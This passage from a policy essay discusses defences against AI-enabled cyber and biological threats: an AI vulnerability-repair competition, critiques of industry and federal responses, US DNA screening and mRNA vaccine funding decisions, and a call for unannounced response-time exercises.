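Work on software defences has advanced further than work on biological ones. Bernardi and colleagues cite a competition that two American research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, set up to develop AI systems that find and repair flaws in critical software. The organisers planted 70 flaws for the final in August 2025, and the competing systems found 54 of them and repaired 43. Even with such systems, a hospital may still have old machines whose software nobody can update.

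Kapoor and Narayanan describe two industry efforts to help defenders, Project Glasswing and OpenAI's cybersecurity grants, as important but insufficient. They think schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies will be at real risk. They also report that the federal government has taken no concrete action even on measures that both sides of the AI debate support, such as independent audits and legal protection for safety researchers. Members of Congress wrote a letter urging better coordination against cyber risks, but it contained only recommendations.

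In biology, the new American policy on DNA screening is an advance, despite gaps in its coverage. Vaccine policy has moved in the other direction. In August 2025, the US health department announced that it would wind down 22 projects to develop mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million. Manufacturers can quickly redesign mRNA vaccines for a new virus, which is why they were among the first available against Covid-19. The department said it would move the money to other types of vaccine that it considered safer and more broadly effective. If those take longer to adapt to an unfamiliar germ, the country will depend more on early detection and protective equipment.

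These decisions show little about how quickly a country could detect such a germ or supply masks to the people who keep its hospitals, food shops and power stations running. Governments could learn more from unannounced exercises that measured how many days each step took. Officials would then know whether they were planning for the 20-day response in the table or the 50-day one.
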